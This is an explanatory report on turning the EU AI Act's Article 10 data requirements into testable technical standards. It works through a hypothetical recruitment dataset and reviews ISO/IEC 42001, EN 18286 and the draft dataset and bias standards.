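# Turning Legal Requirements for AI Training Data into Testable Technical Standards

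## The data rules in the EU AI Act and how standards support them

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties vary with the risk a system poses. Many of them concern high-risk AI systems, which fall into two groups. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring. Annex I lists EU product laws, such as the one on medical devices, and an AI system can be high-risk as a safety component of a product covered by one of those laws.

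Most of the duties fall on the provider, which is the company or public body that develops a system, or has someone develop it, and then markets it or puts it into service under its own name. Before doing so, the provider must make sure the system meets requirements on risk management, data, documentation, logging, transparency, human oversight and accuracy. Article 10 sets the data requirements. Most of these systems learn from past examples and tend to repeat any faults or imbalances in them.

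Article 10 sets no numerical thresholds, such as a minimum sample size or a maximum error rate, and names no test for bias. Someone therefore has to turn its requirements into pass-or-fail criteria. The EU has given much of that job to standards bodies, where experts agree on technical documents that companies may choose to follow.

### What Article 10 requires

Article 3 of the Act, reproduced in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, distinguishes three kinds of data. Training data are the examples used to set a system's learnable parameters. Validation data are used to evaluate the trained system and tune its other settings, for instance to stop it from fitting the training examples so closely that it fails on new ones. They may be part of the training set. Testing data are used to check independently, before the system goes on the market, that it performs as expected.

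The European Commission's *Article 10*, an online copy of the text in force since 27 July 2026, applies the same rules to all three. Paragraph 2 deals with the provider's practices. The provider must govern and manage the data in a way that suits the purpose of the system, with particular attention to:

- (a) the design choices that bear on the data;
- (b) how and where the provider obtained the data and, for personal data, why someone first collected them;
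- (c) preparation, such as labelling, cleaning, updating and aggregating;
- (d) assumptions, above all about what the data are supposed to measure and represent;
- (e) whether the necessary data exist, in sufficient quantity and of a suitable kind;
- (f) possible biases that are likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, especially where the system's outputs influence its later inputs;
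- (g) measures to detect, prevent and mitigate those biases;
- (h) gaps or shortcomings in the data that stand in the way of compliance, and ways to address them.

All eight items describe work, and records such as a log of data sources, a labelling manual or a bias report can show whether the provider did it. But a well-documented dataset can still be bad, so paragraph 3 sets requirements for the data themselves. They must be "relevant" and "sufficiently representative", as well as "free of errors" and "complete", though the last two only "to the best extent possible". They must also have "appropriate statistical properties", including, where applicable, for the persons or groups on whom the provider intends the system to be used. A provider may meet these conditions with one dataset or a combination of several, so a second dataset can fill gaps in the first.

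In that sentence, "relevant" is unqualified, but "sufficiently" softens "representative", and "to the best extent possible" softens both "free of errors" and "complete". The plain-language summary that the European Commission prints above the article omits these qualifiers and describes the data as "relevant, representative, and free of errors". A reader relying on the summary might conclude that a single wrong label breaks the law. The summary has no legal force, as noted on the page.

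All four qualities depend on the system's intended purpose. Article 3 defines this as the use the provider intends, including its context and conditions, as the provider describes it in the instructions, technical documentation and any sales material. The provider therefore determines much of what is required of its data. A narrower purpose calls for narrower data, but a provider cannot easily use the instructions to exclude a use that its sales material promises.

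Paragraph 4 requires the data to take account of the particular features of the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting in which the system will be used, to the extent that the intended purpose requires it. Paragraph 5 used to permit some processing of sensitive personal data for work on bias, but legislators deleted it in 2026 and moved the permission to a new Article 4a. Under paragraph 6, providers of high-risk systems that involve no training, such as a scoring tool built from hand-written rules, must meet the data requirements only for their testing data.

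Article 9(8) requires providers to test their systems against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" whose values they must choose in advance, according to the marked-up text in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Article 10 has no such requirement for datasets, although Article 9(8) shows that the legislators could have included one.

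### A worked example

As a hypothetical example, a provider trains a recruitment tool on 20,000 past job applications and the recruiters' decision on each. Men sent 14,000 of the applications and women 6,000. The recruiters shortlisted 40% of the men and 20% of the women, or 34% overall. Only 400 of the applications came from Portugal. The provider intends the tool for a different mix of applicants, its target population, of whom 45% are women and 20% are in Portugal.

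| Group | Past applications | Share of past applications | Shortlisted | Shortlisting rate | Share of target population |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 14,000 | 70% | 5,600 | 40% | 55% |
| Women | 6,000 | 30% | 1,200 | 20% | 45% |
| Everyone | 20,000 | 100% | 6,800 | 34% | 100% |
| Applicants in Portugal | 400 | 2% | not known | not known | 20% |

Women make up 30% of the data but 45% of the people on whom employers will use the tool. Portugal's share of the data is a tenth of its share of the target population. Both gaps matter under paragraph 3, and Portugal's also matters under paragraph 4 because a country is a geographical setting. The provider cannot tell from Article 10 whether 30% is "sufficiently" close to 45%, or whether 400 Portuguese applications are enough to learn from. It could remove the Portuguese gap by dropping Portugal from the intended purpose, but the tool would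 then no longer cover a fifth of its applicants.

Recruiters also shortlisted women half as often as men. They may have discriminated, or the men and women may have applied for different posts with different odds of being shortlisted, and the table does not show which. Paragraph 2(f) requires the provider to examine the matter and 2(g) requires it to take "appropriate measures", but neither specifies how large a difference in rates counts as bias.

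### From request to presumption of conformity

Since 1985, EU legislators have tended to put only "essential requirements" into product laws and leave the technical detail to harmonised standards, which are European standards that standards bodies write at the European Commission's request to support an EU law. The Commission explained this division of labour in its reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, which investigates maladministration in EU institutions.

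The route begins with a standardisation request from the European Commission. The Commission sent its first request for AI in 2023, before the Act had passed, and replaced it in 2025 with a version that fits the final text. Both went to CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies for general and for electrotechnical subjects. According to the Commission's published answers on AI standards, the request covers ten areas, including the governance and quality of datasets.

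CEN and CENELEC draft the standards through a joint technical committee, JTC 21, set up in June 2021. Its experts come from industry, academia and civil society, and join through their national standards bodies. The European Commission takes part without a vote, and according to its reply to the Ombudsman, seven of its officials had registered as observers. They attend meetings, explain the law and point out problems early, but do not write the text. In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed all the existing drafts. The Commission holds that it has no power to interfere in a standard's technical content as long as the committee follows the proper procedure and the result fits the law. So if a standard ever sets how far 30% may lie from 45% in the recruitment provider's case, the committee will have chosen the figure.

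Once JTC 21 has a mature draft, the national standards bodies open it to public comment in their countries, a stage called the public enquiry. The committee works through the comments. The national bodies also vote on whether the text should become a European standard, and if they approve it, CEN and CENELEC publish it.

Publication alone does not give a standard legal effect under the Act. The Commission first assesses the standard, and for AI it has chosen to use its own staff instead of outside consultants. They check whether the standard guarantees the level of protection the law requires and meets the technical obligations in the request. If it does, the Commission adopts a decision that cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal. An annex to the standard shows which of its clauses correspond to which legal requirements.

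Under Article 40(1), as reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 40*, authorities must presume that a system which conforms to a cited standard meets the Act's requirements "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements". If a standard on datasets covers errors and completeness but not the setting of use, a provider that follows it gets no presumption of conformity with Article 10(4).

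The Commission has described the strength of the presumption in two ways. In its reply to the Ombudsman, it wrote that manufacturers who rely on cited standards are "automatically deemed compliant". In its published answers, it said more cautiously that the presumption shifts the burden of proof, so a public authority has to disprove conformity. The second account fits the word "presumed" better. An authority that found that the recruitment tool failed Portuguese applicants could still act, but it would have to prove that the tool did not conform.

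CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced in July 2026 that EN 18286, on quality management, had been published as the first standard in support of the Act. The Commission's citation of it took effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. Until then, a provider that followed the standard in full gained no presumption of conformity. EN 18286 covers how a provider organises its work but does not specify how good a dataset has to be.

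The European Parliament or a member state can also object that a cited standard does not fully satisfy the law's requirements, and the Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, complained to the European Ombudsman about the drafting of the standards. It said that a few large companies dominate the work and that the public cannot learn whom the experts work for. When the group asked for the experts' affiliations, the Commission answered that it held no documents with that information. The Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) records that on 27 November 2026 the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, called on the Commission to improve matters. The complaint has some weight here because, for providers who follow the standard, "sufficiently representative"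 will in practice mean whatever these experts can agree on.

### Working without a standard

Harmonised standards are voluntary, but a provider that does not use one must satisfy Article 10 directly and show how it does so. Article 11 requires every provider of a high-risk system to draw up technical documentation demonstrating compliance before the system goes on the market. Annex IV lists what the documentation must contain, including a detailed description of the solutions adopted where the provider has applied no harmonised standard. In the conformity assessment, the provider or a notified body, depending on the type of system, must then check those solutions against the text of the Act itself.

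The recruitment tool's provider would therefore choose and defend its own measure of representativeness and its own limit. It might argue that 6,000 applications from women are enough, whatever their share of the total. An authority could disagree, and the provider would have no presumption of conformity to rely on. Choosing and defending these measures may be expensive for a small company.

Two other provisions can help a provider when no standard is available. The first lets the Commission write its own rules, which the Act calls common specifications. *Article 41* allows them only if the standards bodies have refused the request, missed its deadline, ignored its terms or paid too little attention to fundamental rights, and only if no standard has been cited or is likely to be cited within a reasonable period. Common specifications give the same presumption as a cited standard, but they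 are more binding, because a provider that departs from them must justify that its own solution is at least equivalent. If the Commission later cites a standard on the same requirements, it must repeal the common specifications.

The other provision, Article 42, concerns only Article 10(4). According to The Art of Service's *EU AI Act EUAI-Art.40-42*, a vendor's compliance guide, authorities presume that a system meets Article 10(4) if its training data reflect the specific setting of intended use. This helps the provider of the recruitment tool only a little, because it would still have to establish that 400 applications "reflect" Portugal, which is much the same question it faced without the presumption.

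### When the rules apply

Article 10 is in force but does not yet apply. High-risk providers were originally to comply from 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products. The standards were not ready, and several countries had been slow to set up the authorities that would supervise the rules. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law that appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026, gives both reasons for moving the dates:

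- 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, which include recruitment;
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products under the laws in Annex I.

These dates are fixed, whether or not the standards on data are ready. The legislators wrote in a recital, part of the law's non-binding preamble, that the Commission should have supporting measures in place "in due time", but the article that sets the dates does not provide for further delay if those measures are late. Legislators did not postpone the part of the Act that contains Article 40, so the Commission could already cite EN 18286 in October 2026.

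What the duty requires for regulated products may also change. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where product law already gives equivalent protection, and in those cases it may limit requirements of the AI Act, including Article 10. Article 10 no longer applies directly to machinery. Instead, the Commission is to add corresponding requirements to the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028.

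The high-risk rules apply to systems already on the market before the relevant date only if their design changes significantly after it. However, providers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. If the provider in the example lawfully sells its first copy to a private employer in November 2027, it can keep selling the same tool, with the same 400 Portuguese applications in its data, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design.

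## What makes a requirement testable, satisfiable and auditable

A committee that replaces "sufficiently representative" with a technical requirement has to aim for three properties:

- A requirement is testable if a described procedure yields a pass or a fail, so that two competent people who follow it on the same data reach the same result.
- It is satisfiable if some real dataset can meet it at a feasible cost and without breaking another legal duty.
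- It is auditable if an outsider can check it from evidence that exists and that the outsider may see.

A requirement can be testable without being satisfiable. Suppose a standard demanded at least 100 applications for every combination of two sexes, six age bands, 27 countries and ten ethnic groups. Anyone with the data could test that by counting. But the provider of the recruitment tool would need at least 324,000 applications to cover all 3,240 combinations, and it has 20,000. Hardly any applicants may exist for some combinations. The provider would also have to record ethnic origin, which EU law restricts.

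Other requirements can be met but not audited. A standard might require two recruiters to judge each application independently and to agree on at least 90% of them. A provider could do this, count the agreements, and then delete the applications and the separate judgements because data protection law limits how long it may keep them. An outsider could then not verify the count. Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Governance-as-Code*, found a gap of this kind in a chatbot for regulated advisory services. A third of the 42,000 example pairs used to adapt its language model came from a contractor with no documented quality process. The contractor may have checked every pair, but the records do not show whether it did.

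An auditor can also check a requirement thoroughly and learn little about the data. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) connects Article 10 with encryption, pseudonymisation, access controls and accountability procedures where a system relies on personal data. An auditor can confirm that the provider encrypts its 20,000 applications without learning whether 400 applications from Portugal are enough.

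### The parts of a testable requirement

A testable requirement needs six parts. For the share of women in the recruitment data, they could be:

- an object, the thing under test: the 20,000 applications in the training data;
- a property of that object: how closely the share of women matches their share of the target population;
- a measure, which turns the property into a number: the difference between the two shares in percentage points;
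- a test method: count the applications by recorded sex, leave out those with no entry, and take the target share from a named survey;
- a threshold: at most 15 points;
- a rule for uncertainty, which determines the result when the number is only an estimate.

Most of the vocabulary for this already exists. CEN-CENELEC's *Data governance and quality for AI within the European context* (2024), a technical report from JTC 21, defines a measure as a variable whose value comes from measurement, and a property as something a measurement method can quantify. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2025), guidance on writing documents that assessors can use, lists data among the possible objects of assessment. It also advises drafters to keep the requirements for the object separate from the test methods and the rules for conducting assessments. This separation lets a committee improve a test method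 without reopening debate over the required limit.

Drafters can easily forget the uncertainty rule, but it may decide whether the data pass. The gap for women is 45 minus 30, or 15 points, so the data just pass. But suppose the 45% comes from a survey of 1,000 applicants. The usual 95% margin of error is then about 3 points either way, so the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 12 to 18 points. The data pass if the rule uses the best estimate, but fail if it requires the whole range to stay within the limit.

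The choice of measure matters at least as much. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) discusses an app with a claimed accuracy of 99.8% in detecting melanoma, a skin cancer. Melanoma is so rare in the general population that a program that always answered "no melanoma" could score about as well, so a 99% accuracy threshold would be testable but nearly worthless.

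### What the drafting rules say

The ISO/IEC Directives, Part 2, are the drafting rules shared by the two main international standards bodies. CEN-CENELEC's *Internal Regulations* (2022) contain a modified version of the 2021 edition, so much the same rules apply to JTC 21. The Directives define a requirement as a set of objectively verifiable criteria that anyone claiming conformity must meet without deviation. Drafters may include only verifiable requirements and are told to avoid subjective phrases such as "sufficiently strong". "Sufficiently representative" is also subjective, so a drafter who follows the Directives cannot copy it from a law into a standard as a requirement.

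Three verbs separate what a standard demands from what it merely suggests:

- "shall" marks a requirement;
- "should" marks a recommendation, which a user may disregard and still conform;
- "may" marks a permission.

In a statute, "shall" binds everyone the law covers, but in a voluntary standard it binds only those who claim to conform. If JTC 21 wrote that providers "should" compare their data with the target population, a provider that never made the comparison could still claim full conformity.

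CEN-CENELEC's *Checklist* sets further conditions for standards written to support EU law. A draft must not repeat the legal requirements as its own. Nor may it omit technical solutions or allow "users of a document to decide on the specification", which CEN-CENELEC treat as contradicting the legislation. Under the checklist's neutrality principle, a standard should deal with a product's design and properties, not a company's competence or resources. This principle fits Article 10(3), on the qualities of the data, better than Article 10(2), which is mostly about what the provider does. It cannot be an absolute bar in AI, however, since the Commission has cited EN 18286, a standard on how providers organise their work.

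### Four ways to write "sufficiently representative"

A committee could replace the phrase with any of four requirements, each stricter than the one before. The table shows each one applied to the recruitment data.

| Requirement | Result for the recruitment data |
|---|---|
| The provider shall define the target population. | Pass: the provider has written down 45% women and 20% in Portugal |
| The provider shall also report the difference, in percentage points, between each group's share of the data and its share of the target population. | Pass: it reports 15 points for women and 18 for Portugal |
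| Each difference shall stay within a limit that the provider has chosen and justified. | Pass with a limit of 20 points, fail with a limit of 10 |
| Each difference shall be at most 15 points. | Pass for women, fail for Portugal |

Defining the target population takes little effort, and almost any provider can do it. It is also necessary, because nobody can tell whether data are representative without knowing whom they are meant to represent. But a provider can meet this requirement with any dataset, even an empty one.

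Adding a named measure makes it possible to compare products, for example when an employer is choosing between two recruitment tools. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of shared AI metrics across countries, similarly argues that governments can agree on what developers report while keeping different legal limits. The provider still doesn't have to achieve any particular result, and the committee's choice of measure is already contestable. The gaps for women and for Portugal look similar in percentage points, even though women have two-thirds of their proper share and Portugal has only a tenth of its share.

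A threshold chosen by the provider produces a real pass or fail and can fit the product. Paul and Nandy worked out such a scheme for robustness, a system's ability to withstand errors and attacks, which the Act requires at an "appropriate" level. The formula is:

threshold = max(floor, claimed level − tolerated drop)

If a provider claims in its documentation that the system resists 95% of attacks and tolerates a drop of 3 points, the threshold is 92%. With a tolerated drop of 10 points, the same subtraction gives 85%, but a floor of 90% would override that. The floor comes from an external source, such as a published benchmark or, once one exists, a harmonised standard. The claimed rate, the tolerated drop and the floor are all recorded with their sources so that an assessor can dispute them.

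The scheme depends on a floor, which for representativeness would be a maximum gap. Article 10 does not set one. Without it, the recruitment provider can justify a limit of 20 points and pass, while a more careful competitor that sets its limit at 5 points and has a gap of 6 fails despite having better data. With a maximum, the scheme becomes a fixed threshold that providers may tighten.

A fixed threshold is predictable, easy to check and the same for every provider. But it can reward the wrong thing. Under the 15-point limit, a group that makes up 14% of the target population could be missing from the data altogether, and the data would still pass. The provider could bring Portugal up to the required 5% by collecting about 630 more Portuguese applications, or by deleting 12,000 applications from other countries, which would leave 400 Portuguese applications out of 8,000. Deleting is cheaper,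 but it adds no information about Portugal.

### Duties to act, to document and to achieve a result

Only the fixed limit and the provider's own limit require a result in the data itself. Defining a population is an activity, and reporting a difference produces a document. The Act imposes all three kinds of duty. Article 10(2) mostly requires activities, Article 10(3) requires results, and Article 11 requires documentation.

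A provider can fulfil one kind of requirement and fail another. The recruitment provider might examine its data for bias, document thoroughly that recruiters shortlisted women half as often as men, and change nothing. It would have fulfilled the requirements to examine and document. It is harder to say whether it would also have broken the duty to take "appropriate measures", because that duty falls between requiring an activity and requiring a result. The provider must act against bias, but the duty doesn't specify how much remaining bias counts as a failure.

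Documentation requirements are the easiest to check but can be the least informative. Paul and Nandy checked whether the company that made the chatbot's underlying language model had published a machine-readable summary of its training data. The system passed because the company had done so, although the quality of the added examples was partly undocumented. A manual audit of the same chatbot had confirmed eight problems under the Act, and the existing fact sheet flagged none of them. One problem was that the share of answers with invented content rose from 3.2% to 7.1% over six weeks as the operator rebuilt the chatbot's document collection, and nobody updated the fact sheet. This evidence comes from a single high-risk system, which the two researchers judged by their own reading of the law. Still, a duty to keep a document would probably not have revealed the change without a duty to measure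 again.

Standards will probably still focus mainly on activities and documents. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect this of the planned standard on accuracy, because experts have no scientific consensus on acceptable error rates across so many uses and European standards bodies usually avoid hard value judgments. Providers, and ultimately the authorities that enforce the law, would then have to make the key choices.

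### What the qualifiers leave open

The qualifiers in Article 10 are often treated as one general vagueness, but they leave out different parts of a testable requirement.

"Sufficiently" allows the data to differ from the target population but sets no threshold for how much. "Appropriate" is vaguer. Article 10(3) requires "appropriate statistical properties", so a drafter has to decide which properties count before choosing any measure or limit, and a standard that supplied only a number would leave most of that question unanswered.

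"To the best extent possible" is different because it compares the data with what the provider could have achieved. Suppose two providers each have data with 3% wrong labels. One could have corrected them in a week from records it already held, while the other would have had to trace thousands of former applicants. On a natural reading, only the first has broken the law. The phrase keeps the requirement satisfiable, since nobody has to do the impossible, but a single error limit would be a poor translation of it. An assessor would need to know what the provider tried and what further cleaning would have involved. The article also doesn't mention cost, so it is unclear whether "possible" means possible for this provider or for a well-funded one.

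"In view of the intended purpose" is the easiest of the four to work with. It identifies what to compare the data with, and the provider has to describe the purpose in writing anyway. But it makes a single limit for all high-risk systems hard to defend, because a gap that is harmless in one use may be dangerous in another.

### Open-ended law and precise rules

Legal theorists have long argued over how much a law should settle in advance. They call a precise law a "rule" and an open-ended one a "standard", which is confusing here because their "standard" is almost the opposite of what JTC 21 is supposed to produce. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) compares the two in terms of cost. Precise laws usually cost more to write, because someone has to work out beforehand what they should require. Open-ended laws cost more to use, because people have to interpret them before acting and courts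 have to interpret them again afterwards. People are also more likely to comply when they can find out cheaply what the law requires.

A precise rule is therefore more worthwhile when many people face the same question. If it cost €1 million more to write and saved each provider €20,000 in legal and statistical advice, it would recover the extra cost once fifty providers had used it. Hundreds of recruitment tools might justify a rule on recruitment data, but a rare medical use might not justify its own, and a limit designed for recruitment would be little help there. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues go further and conclude that uniform thresholds for accuracy "cannot work" across all high-risk uses. This is a strong argument against a single threshold for every use, but it is weaker against setting a separate threshold for each.

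Kaplow also distinguished how detailed a law is from when its content is decided. The 15-point limit works badly for small groups because it is crude, and a committee could add a minimum number of examples per group and still settle everything in advance. The bad results of simple rules therefore justify leaving a requirement open only if nobody yet knows enough to write better rules. For thresholds that nobody knows yet, *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (2026) suggests that standards could require a gradual release with close monitoring. This could show how the tool treats Portuguese applicants, but a provider has to comply with Article 10 before the first sale.

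The objection to openness is that a standard settles nothing if it hands the choice back to the provider. The European Parliament said in a 2010 resolution that legislators should define the essential requirements precisely and that standards bodies should limit themselves to the technical means of meeting them. The European Commission quotes the resolution in its *Vademecum*, a guide to standardisation requests. But legislators left a question of value open in Article 10, and a committee that declines to answer it leaves it to the companies the law is meant to regulate.

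Paul and Nandy partly answer this objection. They concede that declaring a threshold does not remove the subjectivity, but argue that it makes the subjectivity visible, so an assessor can contest it. A standard that fixed the object, the measure, the test method and the uncertainty rule, and left only the limit to the provider, would settle a good deal. If the standard left the measure open as well, the objection would be right.

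Even in the better case, if the Commission cited such a standard as covering representativeness, the recruitment provider could choose 20 points, write a plausible justification and benefit from the presumption of conformity. An authority that thought 20 points far too many would have no official number to support its objection.

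## Standards for organisations and standards for datasets

Management system standards set requirements for how an organisation runs, not for its data or other products. The best known is ISO 9001, on quality management, which requires a company to set a policy, assign responsibilities, keep records, check its own work and correct its mistakes. A product standard applies to what the company makes, and a dataset standard applies to a collection of data.

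Good management does not guarantee good data. The recruitment provider might review its data every quarter and keep careful minutes, yet still have only 400 applications from Portugal. An auditor of the organisation would find the minutes in order and could miss the shortage, which an assessor of the dataset would find by counting the applications. A disorganised provider might also buy a well-balanced dataset from someone else.

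Article 17 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system, and Article 10 sets requirements for the data itself. By early December 2026, providers had a cited standard for Article 17 but none for Article 10.

### The data controls in ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001:2023 is the international management system standard for AI and applies to organisations of any size that provide or use AI systems. CEN's *Information technology*, the draft of the European edition, has the same clause structure as other management system standards, from leadership and planning to internal audits and improvement. Annex A lists controls, which are measures for dealing with the risks an organisation has identified. The organisation must compare its own measures with this list and record which controls it applies and why it leaves out any others.

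Five of the controls concern data:

| Control | What the organisation must do | What might satisfy it in the recruitment example |
|---|---|---|
| A.7.2 Data for development | Define, document and carry out processes for managing data | A written procedure for storing and updating the applications |
| A.7.3 Acquisition | Determine and document how it acquires and selects data | A list of the employers that supplied applications, with the selection criteria |
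| A.7.4 Quality | Define and document quality requirements, and ensure that the data meet them | A rule that each country must contribute at least 300 applications, and a count |
| A.7.5 Provenance | Define and document a process for recording where data came from and what happened to them | A log of every transfer and change |
| A.7.6 Preparation | Define and document its preparation methods and the criteria for choosing them | A note on how the provider removed duplicates and filled in missing entries |

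Only A.7.4 requires a result in the data themselves, and the organisation decides what that result should be. Portugal's 400 applications are enough if the provider requires 300 per country, but not if it requires 500. According to its introduction, the standard avoids specific guidance on management processes and leaves organisations to combine other standards, accepted frameworks and their own experience, including for data quality.

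These controls overlap a good deal with Article 10(2), which covers what the provider does with its data. Provenance records help with 10(2)(b), on the origin of the data, and preparation records help with 10(2)(c). The controls help much less with Article 10(3), because an organisation can satisfy A.7.4 without checking whether data that meets its own requirement is also "sufficiently representative" in the legal sense.

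### What a certification auditor checks

An organisation can pay an independent certification body to audit it against ISO/IEC 42001. The auditors usually review documents first, then use interviews and samples of records to check how the organisation works in practice. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter audit each year.

For the recruitment provider, the auditors would check whether management has approved an AI policy, whether staff have assessed the tool's risks and its effects on people, and whether anyone has followed up earlier problems. They would also ask for the written data quality requirement and evidence that the provider had applied it. They might object if the requirement were unrelated to the provider's risk assessment. But they would not normally decide how many Portuguese applications a recruitment tool needs, because the standard sets no figure.

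ISO/IEC 42006:2025 sets requirements for the certification bodies. It adds AI-specific requirements, such as what auditors need to know, to the general rules for bodies that certify management systems. The European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) listed it among newly published documents in November 2025. The standard should make certificates from different bodies easier to compare. But auditors still certify only the management system, and certifying management systems does not make a body a notified body under the AI Act.

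### Why ISO/IEC 42001 is not meant to be harmonised

JTC 21 is adopting ISO/IEC 42001 as a European standard and opened the text for public enquiry in November 2025. According to ETUC's newsletter of February 2026, JTC 21 does not intend this standard to be harmonised under the AI Act. Certificates for "EN ISO/IEC 42001" would therefore not prove compliance with the Act, though buyers may soon see them and assume that they do.

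The main obstacle is that ISO/IEC 42001 and the Act define risk differently. ISO/IEC 42001 defines it as the "effect of uncertainty", which may be good or bad, and lets the organisation set its own objectives for AI. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) uses the Act's definition, which combines the probability of harm with its severity. If the recruitment tool rejects qualified Portuguese applicants and no customer notices, the provider's business objectives may be safe even though the applicants have been harmed. ISO/IEC 42001 requires the organisation to assess a system's impact on people, but lets it decide how much impact is acceptable.

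In its 2024 brief *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, found that existing international standards tend to focus on organisations and their objectives, while the Act requires standards that focus on AI systems and the risks they pose to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. The standardisation request therefore allows JTC 21 to use international standards as a basis only where it can ensure that they are compatible with the Act's definitions, aims and obligations.

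ISO/IEC 42001 also omits some of what Article 17 requires. The October 2025 draft of EN 18286, the European standard on quality management, includes a table comparing the two standards. The table shows no counterpart in ISO/IEC 42001 for EN 18286's clause on a strategy for regulatory compliance or for its chapter on operation and control, which covers suppliers, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents.

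The certificate still has uses. An employer choosing between recruitment tools can take it as evidence that an outside party has looked at how the provider manages AI. The employer can also seek its own certificate, because ISO/IEC 42001 covers organisations that use AI as well as those that supply it. A provider that already keeps provenance and preparation records has done part of the work for Article 10(2), but it still has to show an authority that its data meet Article 10(3).

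### EN 18286 and its limits

JTC 21 wrote EN 18286 specifically for the Act. The October 2025 draft, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence — Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2025), defines quality as meeting the regulatory requirements, whereas ISO 9001 counts customers' expectations as part of quality. Under the draft's definition, a recruitment tool that satisfies employers but breaks the law would be of poor quality.

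JTC 21's working group agreed on the draft unanimously on 14 October 2025, but it failed the vote of national standards bodies in the public enquiry that followed. According to Smith in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, the enquiry ran from 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026, giving countries twelve weeks to vote and comment. ETUC reports that the draft fell short both on the number of national members in favour and on the vote weighted by population. The enquiry also produced 1,288 comments.

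The project's editor proposed an answer to each comment, and the working group scheduled five days in London in early March for the disputed ones. The formal vote closed on 11 June 2026, according to CEN's catalogue entry for the standard, *Artificial intelligence* (2026). This time the text passed, and CEN and CENELEC published it in July. The Commission cited it in Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, which appeared in the Official Journal on 14 October. Napolitano (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means*, and Digital Policy Alert both give that date.

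The data management clause in the October 2025 draft sets requirements for the provider's conduct. The provider must set up procedures for data acquisition, collection, analysis, labelling, storage, filtration, mining, aggregation and retention, and for any other operation before the system goes on the market. It must also define processes for data requirements, planning, preparation and decommissioning. If it buys training data from a supplier, it must have procedures to ensure that the data meet the specified requirements. The draft comes closest to thresholds in its clause on testing, which requires "numerical limits, ranges or other suitable and verifiable measures" for accepting results. But the provider chooses the limits, and they apply to tests of the system, not to the dataset.

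Annex ZA, which matches the clauses to the Act, sets the reach of the presumption. In the October 2025 draft, it covers:

- the basic duty in Article 11(1) to draw up technical documentation;
- all the elements of a quality management system in Article 17(1), including the data management procedures in 17(1)(f);
- Article 72, on monitoring after sale.

Coverage of risk management depends on the provider also having a risk management system that complies with Article 9. The table marks Article 17(2), on adapting the quality management system to the provider's size, as "Not covered" and has no row for Article 10. The committee may have changed details in response to the comments, but CEN-CENELEC also described the published standard as a route to compliance with Article 17 in particular.

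A provider that follows EN 18286 can therefore benefit from a presumption that it has proper procedures for collecting and labelling applications, but the presumption does not cover the applications themselves. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* lists data quality among the topics the standard addresses, which readers could easily take to mean more than it does. The October 2025 draft does not require a provider to use a separate dataset standard. It has no normative references (other documents that a user must follow to conform), and it mentions the two planned standards on data only as a source of detailed specifications.

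### What the Commission asked for on data

The standardisation request devotes two sentences to data. The standards must set up specifications for data and data governance, and these must "comprehensively cover all elements" of Article 10. The request gives more detail on accuracy, explaining what the term means and requiring providers to select, declare and reliably measure suitable metrics. It gives no such instructions for representativeness, errors or bias, so the Commission passed on the wording of Article 10 without making it more precise.

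Under the request's general conditions, the specifications must be detailed enough to ensure compliance and, "where applicable", include test methods and objectively verifiable criteria. They must also reflect the state of the art, which the request defines as accepted good practice and not necessarily the latest research. A committee could therefore hardly rely on a new measure of bias that few people have tried outside a laboratory.

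Other conditions leave room for choice. A specification may describe a technology, a process or a method. If the committee cannot cover every intended purpose, it must at least offer a range of technical solutions for the provider to choose from, if possible with guidance on how to choose. This is in tension with CEN-CENELEC's rule against letting users decide on the specification. The two are compatible if the standard defines the options, for example three ways of measuring the Portuguese gap and the conditions for using each, but they are harder to reconcile if the provider may use any measure it can justify.

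The request also requires each standard to state which parts of the law it does not cover. A standard that depends on another may not claim to cover the legal requirements that the other addresses, which could affect how the two data standards work together.

### The two drafts on Article 10

JTC 21 is preparing two standards on data. Work on prEN 18283, about bias, formally began in August 2024, and work on prEN 18284, about datasets, followed in September. The prefix "pr" marks a draft.

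DIN's *Artificial Intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body, gives the scope of the dataset draft. The draft covers how organisations create and manage training, validation and testing data. It also defines metrics and methods for assessing qualities such as representativeness, relevance, completeness and correctness, which closely match the four qualities in Article 10(3). The scope doesn't mention thresholds, but it doesn't rule them out.

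The bias draft covers bias in data and bias from the design of the algorithm. The scope published by DIN includes bias that the provider and deployer do not want "according to their specification" of the system. By February 2026, the description referred to bias that the provider or deployer does not intend, in line with their specifications and within the framework of the Act.

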